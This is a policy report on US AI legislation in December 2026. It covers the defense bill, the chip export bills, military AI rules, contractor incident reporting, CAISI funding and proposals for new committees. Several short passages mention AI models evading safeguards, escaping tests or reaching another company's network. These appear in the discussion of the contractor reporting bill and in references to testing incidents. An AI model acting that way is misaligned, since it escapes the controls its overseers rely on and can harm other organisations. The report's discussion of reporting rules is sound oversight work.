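By December 2026 the annual defense bill was the best remaining chance to pass anything on AI before the 119th Congress ended. House and Senate leaders agreed to add three chip export bills to it, and a new text was ready on 8 December. The deal does not appear to have included general safety rules for frontier developers. Members were already arguing over who should write such rules in January.

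### Why the defense bill was the likeliest vehicle

Congress passes a defense bill every year. President Trump signed the last one, the 65th in a row, on 18 December 2025, according to *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Wilson, 2025). *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that most of the AI measures Congress has enacted since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 were part of a defense bill.

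Last year's defense bill contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. In July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold wrote in *The NDAA* (2026) that they expected the next one to contain perhaps even more, because there would be few other bills to attach them to in an election year. They also thought it could include another attempt to preempt state AI laws, like the one that failed in December 2025.

A senator who dislikes a rule on AI chips in the defense bill has to decide whether to vote against the whole defense program to stop it. But before adding a measure, negotiators normally want the agreement of the leaders of the committees responsible for its subject. Export controls belong to the Senate Banking Committee, so the chip bills needed the approval of its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. By the same custom, a frontier safety bill would have needed the approval of the Commerce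 Committee chairman, Ted Cruz, who had blocked Mark Warner's bill in September and wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws.

The AI provisions that survive negotiations over the defense bill tend to be orders to the Pentagon, as most of those in the 2025 act were. The act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, the same day the minimum standards under the White House accord are due. A separate team has until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing the AI models that the military uses, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems.

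Basumallik and colleagues found weaknesses in both the steering committee and the assessment rule. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The rule counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research. The most powerful models might have very few users, so the military could run them without an assessment.

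One section of the 2025 act does affect private developers, but only those that sell to the military. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards against risks such as insider threats and tampering, and to apply them to contractors that develop or host AI.

### The bill's progress to 8 December

In mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version of the 2027 defense bill in protest at the war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter identification, to the defense bill before sending it to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the SAVE America Act reached him.

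The full Senate does not seem to have passed its own version of the defense bill by mid-October. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

When that happens, the leaders of the two armed services committees usually negotiate a compromise and introduce it as a new bill, which each chamber then passes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be such a compromise. It has a section on a joint explanatory statement, which records how negotiators settled their differences. The text had no bill number yet, so both chambers still had to vote on it.

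The new text has nine divisions. Four cover defense and related energy programs, and two authorize the State Department and the intelligence agencies. The other three are a water resources act, a forest management act and a division called "Other Matters". No division is named for AI or for the SAVE America Act. The water and forest acts show that negotiators were willing to add large measures that have little to do with defense, so the subject of AI safety was not in itself an obstacle. But no frontier bill had a text that the leaders of both parties accepted.

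### What the AI provisions would do, and to whom

Members who voted for the defense bill could truthfully say they had voted for AI legislation, even though the bill imposed no duties on companies that train frontier models. The table groups the main measures by who would have to follow them.

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Main requirement | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | AI chipmakers | No sales of the best chips to China for at least 18 months | Leaders agreed to attach it |
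| Chip Security Act | Exporters of advanced AI chips, under Commerce Department rules | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Leaders agreed to attach it |
| MATCH Act | Makers of chipmaking machines | Limits on sales and servicing in China | Leaders agreed to attach it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and military AI | The Pentagon | Human judgment, fail-safes and records of failures | In the Senate committee's version |
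| AI data-security pilot | The Pentagon | Trial of automated security tools | In the text of 8 December |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | AI companies with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more | Security disclosures and incident reports | Separate bill, proposed by October |

### The chip export bills

Members had been trying since at least July to put three export-control bills aimed at China into the defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the move as a new escalation in the technological rivalry between the two countries. On 3 December, Scott gave the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

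The AI Overwatch Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and comparable chips from other makers, to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, which companies can sell to China if the government approves each case. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for sales of other advanced chips.

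Another part of the act targets Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers in other countries, which lets them use chips without importing them. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November already requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department can withdraw that rule itself, but only Congress could repeal the act.

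The Chip Security Act covers what happens after a legal sale. Today, if a company ships servers to a data center in Southeast Asia and a middleman sends them on to China, the government might learn of it months later or never. With location tracking, the exporter would have a record that the servers had moved.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips and give allied countries 150 days to align their export rules. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators weakened it to require American permission instead.

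In 2025, Nvidia had helped defeat a similar measure from Banks by lobbying, with White House support, to remove it from that year's defense bill. The president could still be an obstacle in 2026. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) described the controls as still under consideration on 3 December.

The chip bills could affect the debate over frontier safety, although they would not require any American laboratory to test a model or report an accident. Speaker Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz both opposed strict rules partly because they feared losing the country's lead over China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, wanted export controls and better security at laboratories to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies", as Newsweek quoted him. If he is right, passing the bills would weaken a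 leading Republican objection to safety rules.

That depends on how well the controls work. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. The controls also take time to work, since Chinese laboratories keep the chips they already own. A member who opposes safety rules on other grounds, such as distrust of federal regulators, would have no reason to change position.

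### Military uses and military contractors

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its version of the bill, which it finished on 10 June. Most of the text came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements:

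- People must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the Pentagon already has but has never clearly defined.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- The system must keep records of how it selected its targets.
- The military must track failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a central repository.
- No AI system may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

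Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, also wanted to ban the use of AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee did not include that ban. It also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology. The House version was less detailed and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including how it identifies the commander responsible for each use of force.

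The incident repository resembles something OpenAI asked for in September, but it would cover only the military's own systems. The Pentagon would have to record a drone's software failing in an exercise, for example, but not a frontier model breaking out of a test at its developer's office.

Gillibrand and Banks came closer to OpenAI's request in a separate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 8 October that the bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million.

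Those companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that it was material.

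If a contractor's model got into another company's network during a test on 1 March, and the contractor concluded on 15 March that the event was material, its report would be due on 22 March. A company that investigated slowly would get more time to report, so the Pentagon's regulations would have to define "material" carefully. The report would go to the Pentagon, which has little reason to warn a civilian company or publish what it learns.

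The government can impose such duties quickly because a company that wants the contract has to accept the terms. A company that doesn't sell to the Pentagon is exempt, however dangerous its models are. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic, with which it was in a legal dispute. A reporting rule tied to current contracts could therefore miss Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable models.

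### CAISI, general safety rules and preemption

OpenAI's blueprint had asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and have it test the most capable models before release. The Senate committee's text of the defense bill relies on a different office for testing, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, which would check whether a weapon or military AI system works in realistic conditions. The administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

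Military testers check whether a system does its job against an enemy, while frontier evaluators have to find out what else a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen or get around its developer's controls. The skills overlap, but a new mandate for the Pentagon's testers would not give CAISI the money, staff or legal powers that OpenAI wanted for it.

The additions that House and Senate leaders had agreed on by early December do not appear to have included CAISI testing, general duties for frontier developers or preemption. The parties had already failed to agree on how to trade federal duties for limits on state laws in Cruz's talks with Amy Klobuchar. To put such a deal in the defense bill, they would have had to reach it in private within days, with the military's program at stake. The chip bills were easier because they had Republican sponsors and the support of Democrats such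 as Elizabeth Warren, and they did not require anyone to give up state AI laws.

### The year-end spending bill

The defense bill sets policy and authorizes programs, but most of the money comes from separate spending bills. Congress can use these for policy too, usually by forbidding an agency to spend money on something. For example, barring the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against state AI laws would in practice stop the suits for a year. Creating a lasting regulator this way is harder because the rules of both chambers discourage new permanent law in spending bills, though leaders often get around those rules in a large year-end package.

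The defense spending bill was still at an early stage in mid-November, though the financial year it covers had begun on 1 October. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dated 15 November, is a draft for the committee to amend. The highlights published in the committee's *Defense, 2027* cover soldiers' pay, munitions, missile defense and aircraft. The bill totals nearly $1.1 trillion.

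A separate spending bill, for the Commerce and Justice departments, funds CAISI. An increase there would have been a small step toward OpenAI's blueprint. CAISI's current budget is $15 million a year, about what the military would spend in seven minutes under the Senate draft. More money would let it hire evaluators and buy computing time, but developers could still refuse to submit their models.

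Congress can also end the year by passing a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's level. That would avoid a shutdown but postpone any increase for CAISI until 2027. As of 8 December, Congress does not appear to have attached any frontier safety or preemption measure to a spending bill.

### Hearings about chips

Committees use hearings to question witnesses and prepare legislation, so they give some idea of what members are likely to act on next. The two leading AI hearings that senators held or planned for December were both about Nvidia:

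| Date | Witness | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December, Senate Banking Committee | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Compliance with export controls |
| 17 December, Senate | Howard Lutnick, Secretary of Commerce | Nvidia chips in China |

The hearings followed a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the November export rule the government's first policy response to the scandal. On 30 November Nvidia announced that its cloud customers outside the United States would have to use software that can track processors for government audits. Senators voted to subpoena Lutnick if he did not appear on the 17th, according to a 4 December headline from Faisal's outlet.

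Neither hearing was about how companies test frontier models or respond when one escapes. Lutnick would still have been a useful witness on that subject, because CAISI is part of his Commerce Department, which would gain new powers under most of the frontier bills. Senators could have asked him whether the department had the staff to use them.

A chip scandal is easier for a committee to investigate than frontier safety. It involves shipments, customers and possible violations of an existing law, and members of both parties agree that the best chips should not reach the Chinese military. A hearing on frontier safety would raise the question of what the law should be, on which they disagree. The scandal also gave members a recent event to cite in support of the chip bills and a witness to question on television. OpenAI's testing incidents in the summer had done something similar for safety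 bills, but Congress left to campaign before it could follow up.

### Should a new committee handle AI?

On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote a letter proposing a Senate select committee on AI. Cruz and some of the Democrats due to become committee chairs in January objected.

A select committee brings together members from several existing committees to work on one subject. The Senate has given some select committees full power to write legislation, as it did for intelligence in 1976, while others can only investigate and recommend. A committee that can only recommend would have to hand its work on a frontier bill to the same chairs who would have handled the subject anyway.

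Existing chairs have good reasons to resist a new committee, with or without legislative powers. One with those powers would take a major subject from them just as they gained control of it. One without them could still compete for witnesses, staff and attention. The chairs' objection is also practical, since the Commerce Committee already has people who know the department that would enforce most of the bills.

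Chuck Schumer tried another way to bypass the committees in 2023, when he was majority leader. He and three other senators held nine closed AI forums with executives, researchers and critics, and published a policy roadmap in May 2024. The forums educated many senators, but the roadmap left the drafting to the regular committees, and Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law.

In the House, Ted Lieu had suggested in September that Democratic leaders set up a bipartisan select committee if they won, and they now had the majority to do it. The House can create a select committee by simple majority, often in the rules package it adopts on the first day of a new Congress. In the Senate, a disputed resolution to create a committee can need 60 votes, as a bill can, so Hickenlooper would have needed Republican support or a wider agreement.

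House Democrats have set up a select committee before. When they took control in 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi created one on climate change over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. The select committee could hold hearings but not approve bills. The main climate bill went through Dingell's old committee two years later, after Henry Waxman had replaced him as chairman. It passed the House but not the Senate. A select committee on AI could likewise draw attention to the problem, but who chairs the committee that can approve bills may matter more.

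Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a committee of both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek. Congress created that body in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology and let it send bills directly to the House and the Senate. An AI committee with the same power would save weeks on a bill because both chambers could start from the same text. But the joint committee also promoted the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977 after critics had complained for years that the two were too close. An AI committee could develop the same problem if members joined it mainly to help companies in their states.

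### The new House caucus

Three House members, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Newsweek described it as the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal, voluntary group that can start work without anyone's permission, but it cannot subpoena witnesses, amend bills or send them to the floor.

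Two of its founders were already sponsors of AI bills, Beyer of the SAFE AI Act and Moran of the House kill-switch bill. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI "a false choice", a position compatible with most of the bills between the White House accord and Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

The caucus will be more useful if it brings in more Republicans. Moran was its only Republican founder. If he can get ten House colleagues to back a single text, its sponsors could show Republican senators that supporting it is politically safe.

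### The committees that would write the law

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in January. The committees will need members, rules and staff before they can consider the bills, so a markup before February would be unusually quick.

In the Senate, a bill that gives the Commerce Department power over frontier developers would normally go to the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, was in line to replace Cruz as chair. She had published principles for a frontier law and opposed weak federal rules that override state ones. Cruz could keep objecting on the floor, but he would no longer decide whether the committee held a markup. Cantwell would also gain the influence over additions to the next defense bill that Cruz had in December.

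House leaders had sent the July FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. A broader bill could go to more committees. Liability for harm from AI and new criminal penalties would interest the Judiciary Committee, and export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee. Each committee can ask for its own changes.

Sponsors therefore have a reason to keep a bill narrow. A bill that only required incident reports to the Commerce Department might have to go through one or two committees. One that also included a right to sue, protection for whistleblowers and limits on chip exports could have to go through five. But the broader bill might attract more supporters, which is one of the better arguments for a select committee with the power to handle all of it.

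Smith thought the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but would not end the differences between state laws. Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert who spoke to Newsweek, advised companies to expect some action on safety and to strengthen their internal controls now. She was less sure that the government could legally order the whole industry to slow down. A company might raise that question in court to challenge the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth.

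### The days left after 8 December

After 8 December, only eight weekdays remained through 18 December, when the session would likely end if Congress followed its usual calendar. Congress could legally stay in session until 3 January.

The eight days were barely enough to pass a disputed frontier bill. If John Thune had had a bill ready for the Senate on Wednesday, 9 December, and filed a motion to end debate on taking it up, senators could have voted on that motion on Friday. If opponents had used their full time, the Senate would probably not have taken up the bill until Monday or Tuesday. A second motion to end debate would then have needed another two days, and debate after that vote could have pushed final passage to Friday, 18 December. The House would have had to pass the same text that day, and the defense and spending bills would have needed the same hours on the Senate floor.

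Cruz's committee does not appear to have marked up his bill in the lame-duck session as of 8 December. The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House, where the Speaker could bring it up under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. But its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, had switched to a version without the limits on state laws.

The Senate could still pass a small bill by unanimous consent. Incident reporting was the most promising subject, because every serious frontier proposal included some form of it and a federal rule could leave state laws in place. But Rand Paul had blocked even John Kennedy's narrow kill-switch bill by objecting. Negotiators could also add a provision to the defense bill if they reopened the text they had just finished. On 8 December the three chip bills were the AI measures closest to becoming law.
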